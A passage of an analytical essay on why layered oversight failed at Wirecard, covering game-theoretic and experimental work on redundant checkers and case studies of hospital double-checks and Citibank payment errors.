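Some investors had bet against Wirecard by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less before returning them. They would profit if the share price fell. On 15 February 2019 BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts. Three days later, BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in the company's shares for two months.

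BaFin prepared the ban quickly. SdK (2021), a German investors' association, reported that Elisabeth Roegele, a BaFin executive director, was dealing with it from Friday 15 to Monday 18 February. Members of parliament later questioned her about it for more than seven hours.

Part of the case for the ban came from prosecutors in Munich. According to three opposition parties' own report on the parliamentary inquiry into Wirecard, *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (FDP, Linke and Grüne, 2021), Wirecard had told the prosecutors that people at the *Financial Times* wanted to bribe the news agency Bloomberg to join in the negative coverage. Bloomberg was supposedly demanding €6 million from Wirecard to turn the offer down, while short sellers prepared a new attack. The prosecutors passed the story to BaFin without checking it.

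The main witnesses for this story were Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, and a British drug dealer convicted of money laundering. In 2015, US authorities had named Marsalek in a request for legal assistance over suspected money laundering. Yet in her fax to BaFin, a senior prosecutor called him Wirecard's "Chief Compliance Officer", the person responsible for making sure a company follows the law.

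The story had therefore reached BaFin through Marsalek, much as PayEasy's emails had reached EY. The prosecutors had added no evidence of their own, although their fax made the story look independently supported. BaFin could have discovered the lack of new evidence by asking the prosecutors what they had checked, or by calling Bloomberg.

BaFin also had evidence against Wirecard. On 28 January an anonymous whistle-blower had sent it a preliminary report by Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm that Wirecard had hired to investigate its subsidiaries. The *Financial Times* reported that the law firm had found evidence of forgery and false accounts. BaFin decided it could not pass the report to FREP without the whistle-blower's consent, and FREP did not receive it until the middle of the year, when Wirecard provided it.

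FDP, Linke and Grüne concluded that the ban was unlawful and rested on invented facts, though they accepted that such bans can be justified in exceptional cases, such as a crisis that threatens the financial system. Their judgement is partisan, since BaFin answered to the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, who was then running for chancellor. ESMA also had a stake in the question, because it had given the ban a favourable opinion in 2019. Its review concentrated on accounting supervision and did not reconsider the ban.

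How people interpreted the ban is less disputed. ClickOrlando's *German finance minister auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021) reported that the ban lent credence to Wirecard's claim that others were manipulating its share price. BaFin strengthened that impression in April 2019 by filing a criminal complaint against journalists and traders for suspected market manipulation.

Even FREP took these actions as a sign that Wirecard had done nothing wrong. It told ESMA that it had not known the reason for the ban and had thought BaFin might have information that the allegations were false. It also doubted the articles about the partner business partly because of the complaint against the journalists. BaFin called this a misunderstanding, since its complaint concerned suspected manipulation, not whether the reports were true.

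BaFin relied on FREP to analyse media reports. It told ESMA that this was appropriate because FREP had a committee for the task and BaFin needed to avoid duplicating FREP's work. The reliance was circular, although a telephone call could have ended it. FREP discounted the reports partly because of what BaFin had done, while BaFin left it to FREP to decide whether such reports mattered.

### The supervisory board and its investigation

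Wirecard's supervisory board was supposed to oversee the executives who supplied most of these explanations. It had no audit committee until 2019, but the full board knew of the allegations from India and of EY's threat to qualify its opinion on the 2016 accounts.

The board's most useful act was to hire KPMG, but the appointment also gave FREP a reason to stop its own work. FREP assumed that an investigation ordered by a supervisory board would cover fraud by top managers, and it did not suspect such fraud when the managers had ordered the investigation themselves. According to ESMA, both of Wirecard's boards had appointed KPMG, which made it hard to tell which assumption applied.

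FREP never contacted Wirecard's supervisory board during the second examination. ESMA understood that FREP would have needed permission from Wirecard's legal representatives, the same managers the board was supposed to oversee, and FREP did not ask for it. ESMA thought a direct conversation with the board would have been useful, particularly about what KPMG was going to investigate.

### What lenders could see

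Wirecard's lenders included Commerzbank, Deutsche Bank and KfW IPEX, part of Germany's state-owned development bank. The report by FDP, Linke and Grüne has a chapter on each. Like any lender, they could read Wirecard's audited accounts and the press, and see that BaFin had banned short selling. But BaFin did not normally announce examinations of a company's accounts. The first it made public was its own examination of Wirecard, in August 2020.

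In the spring of 2019, a lender was therefore more likely to know what BaFin had done about Wirecard's critics than what BaFin had asked FREP to do about Wirecard. The newspaper articles were still a warning sign, and a bank can ask a borrower for evidence that the public never sees. An informed lender could have made a new loan conditional on a direct reply from the bank that supposedly held the escrow money.

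Some lending also depended on Wirecard's share price. In late 2018 the *Financial Times* reported that the owner of a 7 percent stake had pledged almost half of it to an unnamed lender as security for a loan. The pledged shares would protect the lender if the borrower could not repay, but not if Wirecard's accounts were false, because the shares would then be worthless.

The largest new commitment came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which agreed on 24 April 2019 to buy €900 million of five-year Wirecard bonds convertible into shares. The *Financial Times* published another article on the partner business that day, but Wirecard's share price rose 9 percent. FREP told ESMA that the deal was another reason to doubt the newspaper, because investors usually make a comprehensive assessment before investing that much.

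FREP inferred from SoftBank's investment that somebody had checked the accounts. If SoftBank had relied on EY's opinion, as investors normally do, its investment was no additional evidence that the accounts were right. The deal also did not show who would bear the risk. In September, a day after Wirecard's shareholders approved the deal, Credit Suisse sold €900 million of bonds exchangeable for Wirecard shares to a broad group of investors. SoftBank described the sale as a "return optimisation measure".

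### Authorities that looked for themselves

Federal and Bavarian tax auditors examined Wirecard for the years 2010 to 2015. The parliamentary inquiry discussed their work when it questioned a Munich prosecutor in January 2021. The transcript, the Bundestag's *Endgültiges Protokoll (Bandabschrift) 19/20 III* (2021), records a questioner saying that prosecutors had not seen enough initial suspicion to open criminal proceedings. The questioner also cited a *Stern* headline claiming that a tax auditor had been on to Wirecard early but that prosecutors had turned him away. A headline is weak evidence of what the auditor had found, but the episode suggests that somebody outside the accounting system took a suspicion to prosecutors, who had the power to investigate.

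BaFin itself did better in spring 2020. Wirecard had announced on 12 March and 22 April that KPMG had so far found nothing substantial. When KPMG's report appeared on 28 April, Wirecard said it contained no incriminating evidence of false accounts. BaFin began investigating these statements the next day. On 2 June it filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard for misleading the market, and prosecutors searched the company's offices three days later.

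To file the complaint, BaFin only had to compare Wirecard's announcements with what KPMG had written, without proving that the partner business was false. The complaint brought in prosecutors two weeks before Wirecard admitted that it could not account for the €1.9 billion.

### BaFin's defence and the answers to it

BaFin argued that it could not have uncovered the fraud with the powers it had. Its accounting team could not demand account information from banks. BaFin could question anybody and search premises when it investigated market abuse, but it said special rules prevented it from using these powers in accounting examinations. A September 2020 legal opinion by the law professor Uwe Schneider supported this reading. Perversely, BaFin had stronger powers to investigate people who might be manipulating Wirecard's share price than to examine Wirecard's accounts.

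ESMA did not test the legal argument, but it recommended giving the supervisors the broader powers. It acknowledged that even these might not have produced enough evidence before June 2020. It also criticised BaFin for failures that its limited powers do not explain, such as missing relevant articles, not passing on a complaint internally, and not requesting an examination of the 2015 to 2017 accounts.

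BaFin rejected much of this. It said that press coverage and analysts' reports had been mixed, and that after FREP cleared the 2014 accounts, BaFin lacked the specific evidence the law required for a new request. This is a fair defence of its decision in 2017, when it had put the allegations to FREP and received an answer. The defence is weaker for the months after March 2019, because an examination was already open and BaFin could have asked to extend it.

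FREP and BaFin both accused ESMA of judging them with hindsight. ESMA admitted that it could not remove this risk entirely, but some of its findings were positive. It found that both bodies had enough skilled staff for their normal work, and it rated the second examination better than the first. However, it was concerned that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities. It was also concerned that BaFin reported to the finance ministry so often that the ministry could have influenced its decisions, though it found no concrete evidence that the ministry had done so.

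The parliamentary inquiry began in October 2020 and published its final report on 22 June 2021 (Bundestag 2021). Its members divided the blame partly along party lines. Cansel Kiziltepe, a Social Democrat like Scholz, said that EY could and should have noticed the fraud. Hauer, the Christian Democrat, told reporters that the finance ministry "looked the other way" (DW), and he thought it should have intervened over the short-selling ban (Daily Journal). According to ESMA's timeline, BaFin informed the ministry of the ban the day after imposing it. If so, the ministry could have pressed BaFin to lift the ban, but not to drop the plan beforehand.

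The FDP, Linke and Grüne gave the broadest explanation, calling the scandal a collective failure of supervision and blaming a siege mentality towards foreigners and a longing for a national digital champion. Bloomberg's *German siege mentality blamed for failures in Wirecard scandal* reported their view that the authorities had missed many early signs of wrongdoing. The short-selling ban is the best evidence for their view. BaFin's lack of power may explain why it did not find the missing money, but it cannot explain the ban, which BaFin had the power to impose and based on an unchecked story.

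BaFin also had some ways to get evidence from outside Wirecard. On 18 May 2020 it offered to help FREP obtain documents from the supervisors in Dubai, where Wirecard's partner Al Alam had just gone into liquidation. FREP replied eleven days later that it was unclear what information might be available there, and never asked for any. BaFin's market abuse team prepared its own request to a foreign regulator, with questions for Al Alam. The team received documents on 22 September, three months after Wirecard's insolvency.

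## When adding a checker lowers the chance of detection

Wirecard's accounts got past five lines of defence. The usual argument for having so many is that the miss rates of independent checkers multiply. If one checker misses 20 percent of frauds, a second who works independently should miss 20 percent of those, which leaves 4 percent, and a third should cut this to 0.8 percent. Hospitals use the same reasoning. ISMP's *Independent double checks*, guidance on medication safety, cites studies in which a second check caught up to 95 percent of errors, and uses that best result to calculate that a second check can reduce an error rate of 10 percent to 0.5 percent.

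The multiplication assumes that one checker's miss does not make another's more likely, and that each checker works as hard as she would alone. If checkers tend to miss the same frauds, an extra checker may add almost nothing. If each checker works less hard because there are others, a fraud can be more likely to get through than with only one.

### Misses with a shared cause

Suppose three checkers each review the same 1,000 frauds and miss 200. All three miss the same 100 for a shared reason, such as accepting a forged document like the false bank confirmations at Wirecard. Each checker also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine, and these misses are independent. The chance that all three miss any given one of the 900 is one in 729, so about 1.2 more frauds get through on average. About 10.1 percent of the frauds therefore get past all three checkers, compared with 0.8 percent if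 all the misses were independent.

| Checkers | Frauds all of them miss, if misses are independent | Frauds all of them miss, if half of each checker's misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.01% |

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure: several checks fail at once because they share a source, method or assumption. They often estimate it with the beta-factor model, in which beta (β) is the share of one component's failures that also affect all the others. If each checker misses a share m of frauds, n checkers together miss about βm + ((1 − β)m)^n. With m = 0.2, β = 0.5 and n = 3, that is 0.1 + 0.1³, or 10.1 percent. Adding checkers shrinks only the second term, so the miss rate cannot fall below βm, here 10 percent.

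Money is better spent on reducing β. If the checkers used more varied evidence and only a quarter of their misses had a shared cause, two of them would miss about 7 percent of frauds. Even a hundred checkers would miss more than that with β at one half.

The model is crude, since a real forgery might fool two checkers and not the third. It also treats β as a fixed property of the system, which is more reasonable for pumps and valves than for fraud. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that security systems have to withstand intelligent people, who may think of an attack the designers did not. A fraudster who learns that every checker relies on the same letter can concentrate on forging it. β is therefore probably higher for deliberate fraud than for honest mistakes.

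When mistakes are honest, the correlation between two inspectors' misses can be close to zero. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked 60 people to search 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, but did not see a partner's results. First inspectors found 50 percent of the letters and second inspectors found 46 percent. Together they found 71 percent, close to the 73 percent or so expected if their misses had been independent. But several other participants had found the letters these people missed, whereas a good forgery may be invisible to everyone who looks only at the document.

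An extra checker can also introduce a new way to fail. Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* recounts Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines. Adding engines makes a plane less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to be destroyed by an engine fire. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn replied that a larger force can also withstand a traitor better, because it has enough guards to make them work in pairs, and one traitor among 20 does less damage than one among five.

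A new gatekeeper who secretly answers to the company does a great deal of harm if the other gatekeepers take her approval as a reason to stop checking, but little harm if they ignore it.

### When each checker sees the earlier verdicts

Checkers with separate evidence can still lose their independence by watching one another. Suppose a company's accounts are as likely to be false as true, and each checker privately finds evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. The checkers announce their verdicts in turn, and a checker follows her own evidence if it and the earlier verdicts leave the question evenly balanced.

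If the first two approve, the third can infer that both found favourable evidence. Even if her own is unfavourable, theirs outweighs it by two to one, so she approves. The fourth learns nothing from the third's approval, since the third would have approved either way. The fourth therefore approves for the same reason, and so does everyone after her. Economists call this an information cascade.

When the accounts are false, the first two checkers are both wrong 9 percent of the time and both right 49 percent of the time. In the other 42 percent they disagree, so their verdicts cancel out and the third checker is in the same position as the first. A run of mistaken approvals therefore begins in about 15.5 percent of cases (9 divided by 58), whether there are 21 checkers or a thousand. If the same 21 checkers reported privately and the majority decided, false accounts would get through about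 2.6 percent of the time.

Each checker in this example works honestly and carefully and draws a sensible conclusion from what she sees, but after the first few verdicts the remaining checkers' evidence goes unused. Germany's accounting panel, FREP, drew a similar inference when it took SoftBank's investment in Wirecard as a reason to doubt the *Financial Times*.

Real checkers, unlike those in the model, can ask for the evidence behind a verdict. Strong new evidence also ends a cascade. In June 2020, replies from two Philippine banks outweighed a decade of unqualified opinions on Wirecard's accounts.

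### Why two checkers may catch less than one

So far we have assumed that every checker makes a full effort. Now suppose their evidence is independent, but each must decide whether to pay for a check without knowing what the others will do. A company has a 2 percent chance of committing fraud, and a missed fraud costs each checker 1,000 in lawsuits and lost clients. A check costs 10 and catches 80 percent of frauds.

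For a lone checker, checking is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 and costs 10, so she checks. If she knows that a colleague will check, her own work helps only with the 20 percent of frauds that the colleague misses. Checking is then worth 3.2, so she skips it.

If both checkers skip, however, each would do better to check. When nothing distinguishes them, the stable outcome, called a symmetric mixed equilibrium, is that each checks just often enough that the other gains equally from checking and skipping. A checker is indifferent when 16 times the chance that her colleagues fail to catch a fraud equals 10, so that chance must be 62.5 percent.

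With two checkers, this happens when each checks about 47 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.8 × 0.47 is about 0.625. Both miss a fraud with probability 0.625², or about 39 percent, so they catch only 61 percent of frauds. With three checkers, any two must both miss a fraud 62.5 percent of the time, so each misses it about 79 percent of the time. All three miss it about 49 percent of the time, so they catch about 51 percent of frauds. For n checkers, the chance of catching a fraud is 1 − 0.625^(n/(n−1)), which falls towards 37.5 percent as n grows.

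| Checkers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that they catch a fraud | Chance if all of them checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 47% | 61% | 96% |
| 3 | 26% | 51% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 6% | 41% | over 99.99% |

Two checkers together do an average of 0.94 checks, nearly as many as one checker working alone. But 22 percent of the time both check the same company, and 28 percent of the time neither checks it.

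Both checkers are better off than either would be alone. Counting the cost of checking and the losses from missed frauds, a checker expects to lose 14 alone and 12.5 with one or more colleagues. Investors bear the cost of the extra missed frauds, even though they see more signatures than before.

If a check always caught the fraud, this would be the game that Diekmann (1985) described in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for the whole group, so everyone would rather leave the work to somebody else, but everyone loses if nobody volunteers. Diekmann connected the game with diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had studied in bystanders to emergencies.

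The checking game has another stable outcome, in which one checker always checks and the others never do. This catches 80 percent of frauds, so naming one responsible checker works better than splitting responsibility equally among two or ten.

Two full checks would catch 96 percent of frauds, but only if the second checker has a reason to do the work. The second check costs the checker 10 and is worth 3.2 to them, so an expected penalty of more than 6.8 for skipping it is enough. If a supervisor inspects one file in ten for proof that the checker did the work, the fine has to exceed 68. It has to apply whenever the checker skipped the check, whether or not there was a fraud to find.

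A second full check is not always worth its cost. It stops a further 16 percent of frauds, or fraud at 0.32 percent of all companies. At 10 per company, it is worth paying for only if the total loss from a missed fraud, including investors' losses, is more than 3,125.

Sagan also argued that guards may slacken when they know others are on duty, which he called social shirking. In his illustration, as Bunn describes it, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Together, two guards are 84 percent effective, three are 83 percent effective, five are only 56 percent effective, and six provide no protection.

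Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, five guards reach about 92 percent, and larger forces decline slowly. If the cut is 5 percent, the force comes close to 100 percent. Bunn found no public data showing which size of cut was right. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation found that shirking made a guard force less efficient, but shirking was one of its assumptions.

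### What happened when people checked in pairs

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how far effort falls. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some were solely responsible for this check, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was also doing it and that only the pair's joint result would count.

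People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people in pairs checked 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered an average of 125. That was more than one person alone, but in a study of this size the difference could be due to chance. If two people had each checked as many as the lone workers did, and had skipped diagnoses independently, they would have covered about 137. The system made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment measured how much people checked but not how well they detected errors.

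Two related experiments included failures for participants to find. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the task individually found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs then did better than one person. An earlier experiment, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the drop in effort from sharing the task. These results give some support to penalizing people who skip their own check, since even the mild embarrassment of a bad report seems to have been enough to make participants check more.

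It also matters whether the second checker sees the first one's results. In Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically clear. The second inspection was still well worth having. In the last quarter of the images, when the supposed partner stopped marking the target letters, first and second inspectors together found 67 percent of them, compared with 36 percent for people working alone.

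Time spent can also be a poor measure of effort. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked 91 of 96 defects correctly and missed five near the end. People checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Yet both groups examined almost the whole surface of the boards and rated their own effort as high, so a supervisor who looked only at the area covered would not have noticed the difference.

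Experiments on the volunteer's dilemma support only part of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith, in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), tested groups of two to twelve people. As predicted, each person volunteered less often in a larger group. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer, but the opposite happened. *Application*, a chapter that reanalyses their data, fits a model in which the rate of volunteering falls from 67 percent in pairs to 20 percent in groups of twelve. At those rates, about 11 percent of pairs would have no volunteer, compared with 7 percent of groups of twelve. The original theory predicted an increase from 6 percent to 22 percent.

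In a real workplace, even the individual effect may disappear. For *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size* (2022), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired people on a German online job site to rate forum comments. They then offered each team a bonus of €0.90 per member if at least one member did a second round. The teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, with 1,754 workers in total, and between 51 and 55 percent of workers volunteered at each team size.

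Incentives did matter, since workers in a separate group, whose bonus depended only on their own decision, volunteered more often. But team members who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of the model's assumption. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these team members did not want to look selfish. Theory can explain some of these results. Guha (2020) shows in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* that larger groups can be sure of having a volunteer if people dislike uncertain odds.

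In these experiments, people often put in less effort when they share a check, but a pair is rarely less likely to catch a problem than one person alone. The drop from 80 to 61 percent is possible, but the experiments do not confirm it. The participants were also students and casual workers doing short tasks for small sums, with no audit partner pressing them to finish. Gatekeepers may have stronger reasons to check less.

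### Where the model breaks down

Checkers rarely have the same amount to lose. Suppose one would lose 5,000 from a missed fraud and the other 1,000. A check is then worth 16 to the first even when the second certainly checks. The first therefore always checks, the second never does, and together they catch 80 percent of frauds. A checker who would lose less than 625 would not check even if she were alone. Adding her does harm only if someone believes she is checking, as Enron's directors believed Skilling was approving every LJM2 deal.

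Checkers also differ in their skills. Suppose there are two kinds of fraud, each with a probability of 2 percent. The auditor can find only one kind, and the lawyer can find only the other. The lawyer's work then doesn't reduce the value of the auditor's, which remains 16, so both check. Free-riding is a problem mainly among people who can do one another's job.

Even then, a second check may help only if the checker is skilled enough. A randomised trial with simulated medication errors, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), found that independent double-checking helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help early-career nurses. It concluded that training nurses to check well on their own might improve safety more than requiring a second check everywhere.

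The model also covers only a single decision, whereas gatekeepers deal with one another for years. That should help, because an auditor and a bank that meet every year can take turns checking, or refuse to rely again on whoever skipped last year's check. But a long run of clean results may persuade checkers that fraud is rarer than it is. If a lone checker comes to believe that the probability of fraud is below 1.25 percent, a check is worth less than 10 to her and she stops. In the chemical plant experiment, people in pairs checked slightly less as the session went on without a failure, although people working alone checked slightly more.

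The most serious omission is that the fraudster can respond to the checkers. Suppose managers would gain as much from a successful fraud as they would lose if caught. If the chance of detection were below 50 percent, they would all cheat, which would make checking worthwhile. If it were higher, none would cheat, and checkers would have no reason to pay for checks. In the stable outcome, the chance of detection is therefore 50 percent, however many checkers there are.

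The fraud rate rises with the number of checkers. A lone checker finds it worth spending 10 on a check once the fraud rate reaches 1.25 percent. With a colleague who might catch the fraud anyway, she needs a rate of about 1.8 percent, and with two colleagues about 2 percent. As more colleagues are added, the required rate approaches 2.5 percent. Adding checkers can therefore nearly double the fraud rate without making each fraud any harder to detect.

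Deterrence also strengthens the case for requiring one party to check regardless of what it expects to find. If the law required a checker to examine every company, she would catch 80 percent of frauds, and no manager with these incentives would attempt one. Her checks would then find nothing year after year, and they would look like a waste of money to anyone who judged them by their results.

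## How a second signature becomes a formality

Many organisations have a four-eyes rule, under which an action takes effect only after a second person approves it. Banks apply such rules to large payments, hospitals to dangerous medicines and governments to contracts. In the free-riding model, a checker saves effort by skipping the check. Under a four-eyes rule, the second person has to sign, but she can still skip the check by signing without examining what she is approving.

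### What the second person is there to do

To catch a slip, such as an extra zero in a payment, the second person has to work out the right answer herself or compare the entry with the supporting document. She doesn't need much courage to point out the mistake, because the first person also wants the payment to be right.

A second signer may not have to examine anything to stop a dishonest colleague. If two employees each hold one of the two keys to a safe, neither can rob it without the other's help, so the safe is protected from both as long as one of them is honest.

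A second signature also divides the blame between two people. An employee whose manager approved a loan has some protection if the borrower defaults, whether or not the manager read the file.

A rule can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Two colleagues who have worked together for ten years may be good at spotting each other's typing errors and bad at reporting each other's false expenses. A guard with the second key can prevent a theft even if they can't tell whether the cash count is right. Sharing blame requires no checking, so people may want to keep a rule long after it has stopped catching anything.

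### Two nurses and one syringe

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on slips, because an observer can compare the medicine a patient receives with the prescription. At a children's hospital in Sydney, a second nurse had to check most medicines independently, without being told the details by the first nurse beforehand. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

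The rule applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of them independently, or 1 percent. For another 3,296, the first nurse told the second at least one of the details, which researchers call a primed check. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none. A second nurse therefore took part almost every time, but rarely did the independent check that the hospital's policy described.

Priming matters because the second nurse may then check the wrong thing. Suppose a doctor prescribes 1.5 milligrams of a drug and the first nurse misreads this as 15. If she holds up the syringe and says "fifteen milligrams", her colleague looks for 15 milligrams, finds it and agrees. The second nurse has confirmed that the syringe matches what the first nurse said, but not that it matches the prescription. If she had started with the prescription, she might have noticed the error.

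The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of these errors were minor. About 11 percent of the double-checked doses had an error that could have caused moderate or serious harm. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a second check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. A modest benefit is still possible. The nurses did too few independent checks for the study to determine whether such checks work.

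This does not mean the nurses were careless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's units, describes primed checks as "performative at best". They developed because two nurses had to sign for each medicine, but there were often too few people and too little time for two full checks. Some nurses also thought the second check was unnecessary for a familiar patient on an unchanged dose, and one said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

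That nurse was probably right about most doses, which is part of the problem. Suppose one dose in 1,000 has a serious error and a nurse checks 20 doses a shift. She will come across one about once every 50 shifts. If she approved everything without looking, she would still be right 99.9 percent of the time and would rarely find out that she had missed something.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found that nurses also skipped or weakened the check because they were interrupted, the medication room was crowded or no colleague was available. A hospital could fix some of these problems with more staff or a quieter room. Rank is harder to deal with. Zhao and colleagues note that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a medicine that a senior colleague has prepared. Even a careful check does not protect the patient if she finds an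 error and says nothing.

### When second checks helped

The Sydney study also found some evidence in favour of second checks. For 1,577 doses of mostly lower-risk medicines, the second check was optional, and nurses asked for one 416 times. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those 416 doses, even though nearly all the checks were primed. Nurses with less than two years' experience were the most likely to ask. A colleague may be more useful when a nurse is unsure and wants an answer than when both are following a rule. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

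Experiments are better at separating them, but few have been done. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them randomised. One was a simulation with planted errors and 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check identified errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs in which one nurse checked alone. The difference is large, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still failed, and in some of those pairs the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern, or hurried her.

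A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that medication errors were less likely to be harmful if there had been a double check. The audit included only cases where an error had occurred, so it did not measure how often double-checking prevented errors.

Independent checking is also more achievable than the 1 percent figure suggests. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found that nurses at a British children's hospital checked independently about 30 percent of the time, though they knew someone was observing them.

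A required check also takes a lot of staff time, even when it adds little. At the Sydney hospital, each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. That came to about 133 hours a day across the hospital, or A$2.7 million a year, which could have paid for more independent checks on a shorter list of dangerous medicines.

### Citibank's $900 million mistake

A second person can also do the prescribed check properly and still miss the error, if the procedure has them check a form rather than the fact that matters. Enron's approval sheets had this weakness, and the same weakness let a much larger sum through at Citibank.

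Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which meant it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent about $894 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

In a February 2021 decision, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan reconstructed how the mistake happened. The appeals court overturned his ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) but kept the substance of his findings of fact.

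The payment was unusual because some lenders were leaving the loan that day and had to receive the interest they had earned. Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to pay them while keeping the rest of the loan in place, so the staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They planned to send the interest to the lenders and the principal to a "wash account" that would keep the money inside the bank.

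Flexcube had three relevant fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". According to the bank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in all three. If they filled in only the first, the bank would send out the principal along with the interest.

Citibank required three people to approve a payment like this, a process it called six-eye review. Arokia Raj, who worked in India for the contractor Wipro, entered the payment. He put the wash account in the "principal" field and left the other two fields unchanged. Santhosh Ravi, also of Wipro, checked his work. Vincent Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware, gave the final approval, writing that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

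All three believed that the "principal" field was enough. Ravi and Fratta compared Raj's entry with the procedure they had in mind, and it matched. Nothing suggests that either signed without looking, and the three were not covering for one another. This was a common-cause failure because they shared the same mistaken belief, so a fourth reviewer could have helped only by consulting the manual or looking at something other than the field.

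Flexcube also warned that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but the warning did not state the amount. The staff intended to send out $7.8 million in interest, so they would have expected the same warning even if they had filled in every field correctly, and it could not help them see that they were making a different payment.

They needed to know how much money would leave. The software could have asked Fratta to type in the amount he expected, without showing him its own figure, and then compared the two. He would presumably have typed about $7.8 million, and the mismatch would have stopped the payment. This check would have worked even though he misunderstood the three fields.

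The bank discovered the mistake the next day. Fratta first reported it as a fault in Flexcube, apparently still sure that his team had filled in the form correctly.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Judge Furman allowed them to, under a rule that lets creditors keep a mistaken payment if they were owed the money and had no notice of the mistake. *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suppose that such a sophisticated bank had sent so much by accident. Citibank's reputation for careful controls therefore gave the lenders a reason not to question the payment when those controls failed.

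The appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022. Judge Pierre Leval accepted that the lenders had some reasons to think the payment was genuine, including that the amounts exactly matched what Revlon owed them. But he held that there were enough warning signs that they should have asked about it. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* reported that by December Citibank had settled with all ten lenders still in the dispute.

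### Seven hundred alerts and a third pair of eyes

In May 2022, another part of Citigroup, the bank's parent company, had the opposite problem, with software that produced far more warnings than anyone would read. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed this value into the field for the number of units, according to The TRADE's *Trader's error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. This created an order for $444 billion.

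According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the software put 711 alerts in a single window that showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader could not override 65 of the alerts, but the software allowed the other 646 to be dismissed without being read, and the trader dismissed them without reading them all. At five seconds each, reading all 711 would have taken about an hour.

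Two other teams were supposed to watch the trades as they happened. One used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, so it missed most of the value. The other was on leave and had handed its work to colleagues, who did not react to 284 alerts about orders above the size limit. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

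Some automatic controls blocked $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA, which regulates Britain's financial markets. But the London desk had no automatic limit on the total value of an order, although the same desk in New York did. Such a limit would have stopped the whole order without anyone having to read an alert. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

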